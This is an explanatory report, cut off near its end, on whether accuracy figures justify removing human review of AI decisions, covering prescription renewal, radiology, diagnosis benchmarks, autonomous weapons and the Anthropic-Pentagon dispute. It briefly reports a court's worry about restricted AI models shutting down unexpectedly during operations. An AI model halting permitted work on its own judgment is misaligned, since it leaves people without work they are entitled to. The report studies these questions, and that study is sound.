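# How accuracy statistics are used to justify removing human oversight of AI decisions

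## What an accuracy figure measures and what a human reviewer does

When the company Doctronic applied to have its AI system renew prescriptions in Utah, it cited 99.2 percent agreement between the system's treatment plans and those of clinicians. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) includes the company's schedule for phasing out physician approval of each renewal.

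Organisations that automate serious decisions commonly measure how often a system is right, compare that figure with human performance, and then reduce or end human checking. Whether they should is disputed in fields including military targeting, content moderation, medicine and consumer credit. Part of the disagreement is about ethics and law, but much of it arises because accuracy percentages don't mean what they appear to mean, and because people have different ideas of what human reviewers are there to do.

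In this report, *human review* means that a person examines a system's output on a single case and can change it, before or after it takes effect. *System-level oversight* means that people test, audit and correct the system as a whole instead of examining each decision.

### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Some AI systems answer a yes-or-no question about each case, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or a post breaks the rules. A true positive is a case the system correctly flags, and a false positive, or false alarm, is one it flags wrongly. A true negative is a case it correctly leaves unflagged, and a false negative is one it should have flagged but missed. *Accuracy* is the number of true positives and true negatives divided by the total number of cases.

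Accuracy combines both kinds of error, so statisticians also report them separately. *Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases that the system flags, and *specificity* is the share of negative cases that it clears. Someone who has received a result needs different figures, because they want to know how likely that result is to be correct. The *positive predictive value*, also called precision, is the share of flagged cases that are actually positive. The *negative predictive value* is the share of cleared cases that are actually negative.

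Converting sensitivity and specificity into predictive values takes one more number, the *base rate*: the share of all cases that truly have the condition. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of all cases that have the condition and get a flag. The bottom line adds the share that the system flags wrongly. For cleared cases the formula is

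negative predictive value = (specificity × (1 − base rate)) ÷ (specificity × (1 − base rate) + (1 − sensitivity) × base rate)

Accuracy is sensitivity × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate). This is a weighted average, and when the condition is rare, specificity gets nearly all the weight.

Suppose a system examines a million cases, the base rate is 1 percent, and sensitivity and specificity are both 99 percent.

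| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,900 | 9,900 | 19,800 |
| Cleared | 100 | 980,100 | 980,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system is right in 990,000 of 1,000,000 cases, so its accuracy is 99 percent. Half of its flags are false, but its clearances are almost always correct, with a negative predictive value of 99.99 percent. A rule that never flags anyone is also 99 percent accurate, but it finds none of the 10,000 true cases.

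If only the base rate changes, accuracy stays at 99 percent, because sensitivity and specificity are equal in this example. But the positive predictive value falls from 92 percent at a base rate of 10 percent to 9 percent at a base rate of 0.1 percent. An organisation that tests a system where the condition is common and then uses it where the condition is rare will get many more false flags for each true one, even if the system still tells the cases apart equally well.

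*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) recounts the textbook example of breast screening. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, a specificity of 90 percent and a base rate of 1 percent, only about 7 percent of women who test positive once have cancer. The test's accuracy is about 90 percent. A rule that tells every woman she is healthy would be 99 percent accurate, but nobody would replace screening with it. The paper notes that even physicians mistakenly report the sensitivity when asked about the predictive value.

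### Thresholds, rankings and the reference standard

Most systems compute a score for each case and flag those above a *threshold* chosen by the operator. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases. Suppose the operator of the system in the table raises it until sensitivity falls to 80 percent and specificity rises to 99.9 percent. False alarms drop from 9,900 to 990, missed cases climb from 100 to 2,000, and accuracy improves from 99 to 99.7 percent. If a missed case does more than about 4.7 times the harm of a false alarm, the original threshold is better despite its lower accuracy.

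Researchers who want a figure that does not depend on the threshold often report the *area under the curve*. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the area depends only on the ranking, halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though a patient whose real risk is 20 percent would then be told it is 10 percent.

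That limit matters in medicine, where doctors use the scores as estimates of risk. In *Auto-MD-bench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) evaluated four AI agents that build medical prediction models and concluded that the main performance measure was not enough to judge the results. For clinical use, models must also be calibrated, meaning that about 20 of every 100 patients with a score of 20 percent have the condition, and they must work reliably across different groups of patients.

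Each of these figures depends on a *reference standard*, the answer that evaluators treat as correct when they count a system's errors. It may be a later fact, such as a biopsy result, the verdict of an expert panel, or what a human decision-maker did in the same case. If it is the human's decision, the figure measures agreement. Evaluators then count an error whenever the system differs from the person, even if the person was wrong, and a success when both make the same mistake. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) reports a figure of this kind, 99.2 percent, for Doctronic. High agreement is evidence that a system behaves like the people it would replace, but it cannot establish that the system makes fewer errors than they do.

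### What reviewers do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. An overseer has to understand when action is necessary and have the power to take it. Organisations arrange oversight in several ways, and the differences matter when someone proposes to reduce it.

Under *review before a decision*, nothing takes effect until a person approves it, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report. Under *supervision with a power to stop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can halt it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, cautions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that human judgment helps in unforeseen situations only if the operator has enough time to react and an interface that supports quick intervention.

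*Review on appeal* starts with a complaint, which skews the cases reviewers see. People whose posts or loan applications a system wrongly rejects have a reason to object, but a patient whose tumour the system missed does not know there is anything to contest. An *audit of samples* avoids this skew if the auditor draws cases at random, but it usually comes too late for the person concerned and can easily miss rare errors. In the worked example, an auditor who checked 1,000 cleared cases would have about a one in ten chance of finding even one missed case. Audits mostly serve system-level oversight. Utah's plan starts with approval of every renewal and ends with review of a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent, and a company could truthfully describe either as "physician review".

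Reviewers have error rates too. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong, so reviewers have a sensitivity and specificity of their own. A hypothetical reviewer, judging independently of the system, reverses 90 percent of its wrong outputs and mistakenly reverses 3 percent of its right ones. If this person reviews all one million cases in the worked example, they repair 9,000 errors and introduce 29,700, so the total rises from 10,000 to 30,700. If they review only the flagged cases, the total falls to about 1,400. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, would lower the 90 percent figure.

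Catching errors is only one reason to have a reviewer. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), and complain that policymakers who put a human into a process rarely say which they intend. One is to have someone who can take over or shut the system down in an emergency. Several of the others bear directly on whether an accuracy figure is enough to decide if a reviewer is needed.

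One job of a human reviewer is to give reasons for a decision. Societies have long-established ways to question human decision-makers and find flaws in their reasoning, whereas investigators often struggle to reconstruct how an algorithm failed. A reviewer can explain a decision to the person affected and answer objections only if they have weighed the case, not just clicked "approve".

Review also assigns responsibility by attaching a named person to the outcome, whom a court or licensing board can hold to account. That person can become a scapegoat. Crootof, Kaminski and Price recount the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors after helmsmen using a new navigation system lost track of which station was steering. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. *Formalising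 Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against such scapegoating in general, because human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail in ways the human could not control. A signature on each decision is therefore weak evidence that anyone is responsible for it in a sense worth preserving.

Reviewers also produce data on mistakes. Each time a reviewer overturns an output, the organisation learns of a probable error and can look for others like it. Utah, for example, requires monthly figures on how often physicians agreed with the system, separately for approvals and denials. If the physician's decision is treated as correct, these figures are the system's positive and negative predictive values. An organisation that ends review stops collecting this data and relies on an increasingly old accuracy estimate. Auditing a sample of decisions would let it continue collecting some of the data.

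Finally, a reviewer may notice something that nobody asked about. In a letter opposing prescription renewals that no physician reviews at the time, the American College of Physicians argues that a refill request can be an opportunity to identify a worsening condition or a complication of the drug. If evaluators score only whether the renewal was proper, the accuracy figure doesn't include such discoveries.

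### The argument for removing review

Written out in full, the argument that leads from an accuracy figure to the removal of review has four premises:

1. The system makes fewer errors than the reviewers do.
2. The cases in the test resemble the real ones.
3. The errors that the evaluators counted are the ones that matter.
4. Review does nothing except catch errors.

If all of these claims hold, it is hard to see what anyone loses when the reviewers are removed, but the claim that the system errs less needs care even on its own. Removing a reviewer replaces the system plus the reviewer with the system alone, and comparing the system with a person working alone does not measure that change. A reviewer who is worse than the system overall can still improve the result if the two make mistakes on different cases. Gaube and colleagues call it synergy when a human and a machine together outperform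 either one alone. The opposite also happens, and Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn that a combined arrangement can have both human bias and machine inflexibility. An organisation must measure which of the two it has, because the system's accuracy figure does not show this.

The cases a system meets in use can differ from those in its test in ways that nobody planned for. The EDPS describes as flawed the assumption that automated systems will operate only within predetermined conditions. Its example is a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. Statisticians speak of *distribution shift* when the cases a system meets change and no longer resemble those in the test. In medicine, test cases often differ from real ones from the start. According to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment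 in *Nature Medicine*, leading language models can match or outperform clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, but most of the studies rely on simulated vignettes and structured case narratives, which do not establish safety in real patient care.

As the threshold example shows, an operator can cut total errors by 70 percent while missing twenty times as many true cases. Someone has to decide how to weigh missed cases against false alarms, and judging a system by its total errors means treating the two as equally bad.

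The main positions on removing review differ on these premises. Those who would drop it once the system makes fewer mistakes accept all four, or think that whatever else reviewers contribute is worth less than the errors avoided. Those who would keep a human decision whatever the error rate deny that review only catches errors. Those who would oversee the system as a whole doubt that case-by-case reviewers catch many errors, but they want people to keep testing whether the cases still resemble those in the test and whether the evaluators are counting the right errors.

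## The case for dropping review when the system makes fewer mistakes

Seventy years of research supports the claim that a system can make fewer errors than the experts who would check it, though most of that research studied methods far simpler than today's AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions that experts made by weighing the facts about a person with predictions made by putting those facts into a formula or table, which gives the same answer whoever applies it. He found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them, that compared the two methods on questions such as who would break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

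William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent. The formulas kept their advantage regardless of the experts' experience, and the experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview with the person. Many of the studies ended in a near tie, but people who want to drop review can use those results too, because a formula costs almost nothing to run.

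These studies mostly compared an expert working alone with a formula working alone, whereas a reviewer sees the formula's prediction and decides whether to overrule it. Meehl illustrated the difficulty with a famous example, in which a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The observer should overrule the formula, but Meehl worried that experts would see such exceptions far too often. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula spoiled more of its predictions than they corrected. Separate experiments have examined whether this still holds for people working with modern AI.

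### Inconsistent judgment

One reason experts lose to formulas is that they disagree with each other and with themselves. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation in judgments that should be identical *noise*, and their book *Noise* (2021) collects examples. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters who priced the same risk to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent. In a study of US asylum cases, one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another admitted 88 percent, even though applicants were assigned to judges at random.

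The book's argument depends on an equation from statistics:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average. Suppose claims adjusters undervalue claims by $2,000 on average, with a spread of $4,000. Working in thousands of dollars, their mean squared error is 2² + 4² = 20. A formula that undervalues every claim by exactly $3,000 has a mean squared error of 3² = 9, less than half the adjusters', even though it is more biased than the people it replaces.

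The best objection comes from the same numbers. Across a thousand claims, the adjusters' scattered errors partly cancel out, and claimants lose about $2 million in total. Under the formula, every claimant loses, for a total of $3 million. A consistent system repeats its mistake in every case, and if the mistake affects one kind of person, nobody in that group has the chance of a better result from a different judge. Defenders of automation can fairly answer that a constant error is much easier to find and fix than a scattered one, but somebody still has to look for it. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein themselves spend much of the book on making human judgment more disciplined rather than on getting rid of it.

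### The people whom review harms

The moral argument starts from the observation that review has victims too. It runs as follows:

1. Wrong decisions and late decisions harm people.
2. Where review adds errors or delay on balance, some people suffer harm that they would have escaped without it.
3. Their harm matters as much as the harm from a machine's mistake, even if nobody ever learns who they are.
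4. Whoever keeps the review therefore has to show that it achieves something worth that harm.

Under this argument, people who want to keep human review have to justify it. Most people feel that removing a human safeguard needs a justification and that keeping one does not, perhaps because a patient injured by an unsupervised machine can be identified and can sue, while patients whose correct results were overturned by a tired reviewer are harder to find.

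How often would review add errors? Suppose reviewers repair a share *r* of the system's wrong outputs and spoil a share *s* of its right ones. If the system's error rate is *e*, they repair *r* × *e* and introduce *s* × (1 − *e*), so review reduces the total only when

*e* > *s* ÷ (*r* + *s*)

The hypothetical reviewer in the previous section repaired 90 percent of wrong outputs and spoiled 3 percent of right ones, so review breaks even when the system's error rate is 3.2 percent. The system was wrong in only 1 percent of cases, so reviewing all of them added more errors than it removed. Each time the system improves, reviewers must become more careful about reversing it to avoid doing more harm than good. This is a strong argument, and it applies even to diligent, competent reviewers.

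This argument applies only to reviewing every decision. Half of that system's flags were wrong, but almost none of its clearances were, so an organisation should keep reviewing the flags and stop reviewing the clearances. Even reviewing every decision may be justified, despite the extra errors, if the mistakes reviewers correct are deadly and the ones they introduce are only annoying.

Supporters of automation also argue that waiting for a clinician delays care. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, the company renewing prescriptions in Utah, says that renewals are hard to get and that when people with a chronic condition go without their medication, "terrible things happen." *Utah tests AI to renew prescriptions without doctors* (Salivio, 2026) reports that state officials see the scheme as a response to rising costs and a shortage of clinicians, especially in rural areas. Mitchell Katz,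 who runs New York City's public hospital system, has made a similar claim about radiology, saying that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." Seth, a neuroradiologist who works for the AI company Rad AI, rejects that claim in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, but agrees that the United States will be short of radiologists for decades. Seth answers that radiologists' salaries make up less than 1 percent of hospital operating costs, so replacing them would save little. This is a good reply to the argument about money, but it doesn't help patients who wait weeks for someone to read a scan.

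In content moderation, the work injures the reviewers. Moderators watch killings, child abuse and suicides so that users don't have to. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle *Scola v. Facebook*, a lawsuit in which American moderators said that the job had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and similar conditions. If software could remove such material just as accurately, a company that keeps people looking at it is hurting them for no benefit to anyone else. Some people would still have to label examples and check samples, but far fewer would need to see the worst material.

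### The chest X-ray as a blood count

The chest radiologist Saurabh Jha defended dropping review in a debate at the December 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). He argued that the chest X-ray is no longer a diagnostic test. He said hospitals take so many, often just to confirm that a tube is in the right place, that each one is now "a data point", like a white blood cell count. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* reports his point that when a machine counts a patient's white cells, no pathologist recounts them.

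For portable X-rays, which staff take at the bedside, Jha wanted the AI to report only where the tubes and lines are, whether the lungs hold more or less air than before, and whether air has leaked around a lung. According to Klenske, who covered the debate for the society's daily bulletin, Jha also cited studies in which chest radiologists did worse with AI than without it, and asked what the point of the technology was if a radiologist still had to check every image. In Jha's view, radiologists spend too much time on easy cases and too little on hard ones.

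The blood count is of limited use as a precedent for dropping review, because its reliability depends on oversight of the machine and human review of unusual samples. US laboratories can release counts without checking each one because federal rules require them to test the machine regularly. They run control samples with known values on each day of testing, and they take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends specimens whose values the laboratory does not know. When a count is very abnormal or the analyser raises a warning, a technologist examines the blood under a microscope. In 2005 an international group of haematology specialists published 41 rules for deciding when this is needed. X-ray reports are harder to control this way, because no manufacturer sells an equivalent of the control sample with a certified correct report.

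Jha would probably accept much of this, having said that radiologists would become "quality control". Warren Gefter, Jha's opponent in the debate, doubted that this quality control exists yet, saying that autonomous reading would need reliable real-time detection of drift (gradual changes in the images or in the system's performance) and that no such methods were available. Gefter also listed mistakes no radiologist would make, such as reporting an artificial hip on a chest X-ray. But Gefter accepted autonomous AI for some narrow jobs, including picking out normal X-rays and screening for tuberculosis where radiologists are scarce. The two disagreed about how far to extend its use and how soon.

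In an informal poll of the bulletin's readers, 68.4 percent sided with Gefter and 31.6 percent with Jha. The poll measures opinion in a profession with a stake in the answer, and is weak evidence about whether the machines are good enough. Better evidence comes from Eun Kyoung Hong, the Stanford radiologist who judged the debate. RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* describes Hong's comparison of four systems that write X-ray reports. Depending on the system, radiologists found between 28 and 67 percent of reports acceptable, and between 5 and 55 percent contained statements with no basis in the input. If a patient's report depends on which product the hospital bought, the kind of noise that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein complain about returns. Hong expected developers to solve the problem of invented findings "very soon", and figures from 2025 may already be too pessimistic, but a hospital still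 needs the figures for its own system.

### "Better than doctors"

Doctronic's other founder, the surgeon Adam Oskowitz, makes a stronger claim than Jha. He said of prescription renewals that the "AI is actually better than doctors at doing this" because it runs safety checks doctors often skip. He also predicted that it would be "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The system passes uncertain cases to a physician, the pilot excludes riskier drugs such as painkillers, and the company has bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Salivio reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and renewals in that class then go ahead without this review.

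Oskowitz may be right about the checks, since software looks up drug interactions every time. But the company's figure of 99.2 percent agreement comes from 500 urgent care cases, so the system and the physicians differed on four treatment plans. Even if the system was right all four times, this would be very weak evidence for "infinitely safer". Deciding how to treat a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether to continue a long-standing prescription.

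Microsoft has much better evidence that a machine can beat doctors, not just agree with them. Its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, uses a language model to play a panel of physicians who debate a case. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version with five roles, including one that kept a ranked list of possible diseases, one that challenged the leading diagnosis and one that objected to expensive tests. The researchers built their test from case reports published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI being tested reads a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name the disease. A second language model holds the full file and reveals only what is requested. A third scores the diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a score of four or more counts as correct.

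In that first study, 21 general physicians got about 20 percent of the cases right, compared with 85.5 percent for the most accurate version of MAI-DxO. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) argued in *AI vs doctors* that the comparison was unfair because the physicians could not use textbooks or consult colleagues, and that 21 people were too few for broad conclusions.

The version that appeared in *Science* in October 2026 met part of this criticism. Microsoft let physicians use textbooks and the internet, and added 325 emergency department cases to the 304 from the journal. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) quotes the main results:

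| Cases | MAI-DxO | General physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases from the journal | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The "4 times" in the headlines comes from comparing the system with physicians who scored 22 percent without reference materials. With textbooks and the internet, physicians scored 14 points higher but still trailed the system by 47 points. A gap that large is hard to explain away. On difficult written cases, the system diagnoses far better than a general physician working alone.

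A hospital, however, rarely leaves such a case to a general physician working alone. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft did not test specialist teams and that the simulations measured no patient outcomes. Nori and colleagues had also acknowledged that none of the journal's patients was healthy, so they could not measure false positives, and diagnosing disease in healthy people would not have lowered the system's score. The new emergency cases are more ordinary, but all of them ended in hospital admission, so they still exclude people whom doctors examine and send home. The simulations also do not require anyone to get a clear story from a frightened patient. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health AI team, criticised older multiple-choice tests on similar grounds, saying, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice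 summary" (The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

Microsoft presents the system as an aid to diagnosis. The company plans to test it on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. That study could provide some of the evidence that the simulations lack.

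### Robots and the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, extended the argument to robots that kill in war. In the technical report *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2007), Arkin conceded that robots would not behave perfectly in battle, but was convinced that "they can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". Arkin argued that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target. It feels no fear or desire for revenge. It could also record what the soldiers around it do, which might discourage them from committing crimes.

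Arkin compared this with a low human standard. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. His proposed design included an "ethical governor", a component that would check every planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and block any that broke them.

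The computer scientist Noel Sharkey replied in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that the governor needs information no machine can reliably provide. It can forbid attacks on civilians only if it has data identifying them, and it must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, which no sensor measures. Arkin's position allowed for this objection. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) favoured a moratorium while researchers found out whether the technology could save civilians, and did not rule out a ban if it could not. Arkin argues that armies should use robots if they prove better than soldiers at sparing civilians, so the argument does not support using a weapon that has not passed such a test.

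### What the case needs

The moral argument works only if the system alone does less harm than the system with the best review the organisation could afford. Almost all the evidence above compares a machine with a person working separately, not with a machine whose decisions a person reviews. An organisation also has to consider cheaper kinds of review, such as checking only the flags, before it concludes that reviewers do more harm than good.

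A lower error rate justifies dropping review only if it holds for the cases the system will meet and the errors are weighted by the damage they do. The research that began with Meehl is strong on the first point, because many of its studies checked predictions against what later happened, such as whether a prisoner reoffended. Microsoft's study is weaker on this point for now, and Arkin had no performance data.

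The more careful advocates say that something else will do the jobs reviewers do besides catching errors. Doctronic offers insurance in place of a doctor's liability, Arkin's robots would keep records, and Jha would turn radiologists into quality controllers. Each substitute has to work as well as its inventor hopes. Quality control matters most, because the system has to stay better than the reviewers after they have gone, when their daily corrections can no longer show that it has got worse.

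## The case for keeping a human decision whatever the error rate

People who campaign for humans to make serious decisions often give two reasons without distinguishing between them. One is that the machine still makes too many mistakes. The other is that people owe it to each other to make certain decisions themselves, because only a person can grasp what is at stake and answer for the choice. Only the first reason depends on how accurate the machine is. To find out which reason someone holds, one can ask whether they would still want a human to decide if the machine never made a mistake.

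### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied its AI model Claude to the US military on terms that ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would not drop the two restrictions.

On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", limiting the claim to "today". He added that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable. Someone who thought these weapons wrong in themselves would be unlikely to offer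 that help. But Amodei objected to surveillance as "incompatible with democratic values". Better accuracy would not answer that objection, and might make the surveillance worse.

Hegseth barely disputed the point about reliability. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he told Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department. When Anthropic still refused, he designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. The America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, argued that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the President and the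 public. This is also an argument of principle that doesn't depend on error rates. Both sides could claim to be defending accountable human decisions, but they disagreed about whether a supplier may insist on them.

The courts have split over the designation, though neither ruling depended on whether Claude can be trusted to choose targets. Hegseth had used two laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one of them as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, a reliability concern that counts against restrictions on AI rather than for them. Bot Mutiny's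 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, who thought Congress never meant the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged that it would probably agree.

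Amodei gives no error rate in his statement and doesn't specify what level of reliability would be good enough. This matters because an argument for human decisions that rests on reliability fails once weapons are reliable enough. Suppose soldiers wrongly hit a civilian in 3 of every 100 strikes. The argument holds if an autonomous weapon does so in 5, but fails if the next version does so in 1, unless whoever makes the argument wants a wider margin. The self-driving car company Waymo expects its cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. Engineers might build a weapon that meets that standard, which here means wrongly hitting a civilian in at most 3 of every 1,000 strikes. Amodei could still fairly object that we learn little from a test range about how the weapon would perform against an enemy who is trying to fool it, but this is an objection to the test, and a better test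 would answer it.

### Dignity

The comparison with Waymo comes from a brief that fourteen Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) filed in support of Anthropic. They told the court that their objection went further than Anthropic's, because they would reject autonomous weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable". They believe a just act of war requires a person to judge whether the force used in that particular attack is proportionate and respects the immunity of civilians. In their view, this judgment takes practical wisdom, which pattern matching cannot replace.

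Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, gave the best-known secular version in his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council on "lethal autonomous robotics". Heyns had doubts about reliability as well, and asked governments for a moratorium. But he also asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they saved lives on average. If it is, he argued, no level of technical competence can justify using them. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

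1. To kill someone without taking in what their life is worth is to treat them as an object.
2. Only a being that understands death can take this in.
3. A machine does not understand death, however well it picks its targets.
4. So a person whom a machine selects and kills dies as an object, even when the killing is otherwise lawful.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, drew on law to reach a similar conclusion in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), arguing that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered the reasons for it. He compared this with a trial, where the accused can challenge both the rule and its application, and can appeal to somebody capable of understanding. The International Committee of the Red Cross took up the dignity argument in *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), holding that it matters how people come to be killed as well as whether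 they are.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is harder to defend in war. A gunner who shells a position twenty kilometres away doesn't know who is there or anything about their lives. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Ethics and Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016) that much killing by humans already lacks dignity, and that it is hard to see what the dead gain from being killed by a human.

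Defenders can reply that somebody at least decided to fire on that place at that time, but a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a particular area for an hour has also decided something. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the "human judgment" required by Pentagon policy can consist of assessing the situation and choosing to deploy a weapon that then works alone. The disagreement is therefore about how specific the human decision has to be. The theologians want one for each attack. That standard would also make a good deal of artillery fire wrong, which some of them may be willing to accept.

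### Someone to answer for the decision

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow based the case on responsibility. He imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers could not predict what it would do after it had learned from experience, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, and that an army may not use weapons if nobody can be held responsible for such deaths.

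In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. The officer could then become a scapegoat, as people can in other human-in-the-loop arrangements.

The risk that nobody can be held responsible for a weapon's mistakes depends on how predictable the weapon is, so the responsibility argument rests partly on the accuracy figures. An officer who knows from good tests that a weapon will hit civilians in 1 strike out of 100, and who launches 200 strikes, should expect about two such strikes. It is fair to hold that officer to account for them, much as we hold a factory owner to account for accidents that were bound to happen. As the figures become more trustworthy, responsibility for the system starts to replace responsibility for each decision. Even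 so, the officer can tell a bereaved family that the overall risk was acceptable but cannot give them anyone's reason for choosing their son, since no person made that choice.

### Reasons and the chance to contest them

For non-lethal decisions, the strongest argument of principle is that people should be able to learn why a decision went against them and to contest it. The legal scholar Danielle Citron based this argument on failures in American public administration in *Technological Due Process* (2008). In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. One rule denied treatment to patients with breast and cervical cancer on grounds that the law did not allow. Because the computer applied these rules perfectly, an evaluator who compared its outputs with its own rulebook would have found no errors, whereas a patient who could demand the reason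 for a refusal had some chance of exposing the rule. Citron wanted systems to record the rules behind each decision and hearing officers to explain how far they had relied on the computer. She also thought agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion.

However accurate a formula is overall, a person it scores may have no way to check their own result, as a dispute in Houston shows. The school district used a private company's secret formula to score teachers, and could dismiss those with low scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go forward because they had no way to find out whether their scores were right. Correcting one teacher's score could have changed the scores of others, so the district did not promptly fix even a mistake it knew about.

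In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban proposed a general right to object to AI decisions and get a real answer, though a machine could still make the first decision. They started from Article 22 of Europe's data protection law, which lets people contest some fully automated decisions, and argued that American policy had concentrated on checking whole systems and neglected the individual. They pointed out that the law already handles challenges on a large scale, as with disputed credit card bills.

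The argument for keeping a human decision still holds when accuracy improves. If a benefits system is right 99.9 percent of the time and handles a million claims, a thousand people get the wrong answer, and the high accuracy rate does not help any of them. The accuracy rate also cannot settle a complaint that the rule itself is unfair, because evaluators use that rule to decide what counts as an error.

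### Huq's objection

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined the possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and found that none supports it. He argued that machines are often more accurate than people. The state can let people take part in an automated process by submitting evidence, and the reasons humans give are not as good as they look, since officials often work them out after deciding. Machines treat people as members of a group, but experienced judges also generalise from past cases. Huq thought that harms to society at large could not justify the right either. He proposed instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that the state has built and tested with due process, privacy and equality in mind.

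I find most of this persuasive as an attack on a *general* right.

 

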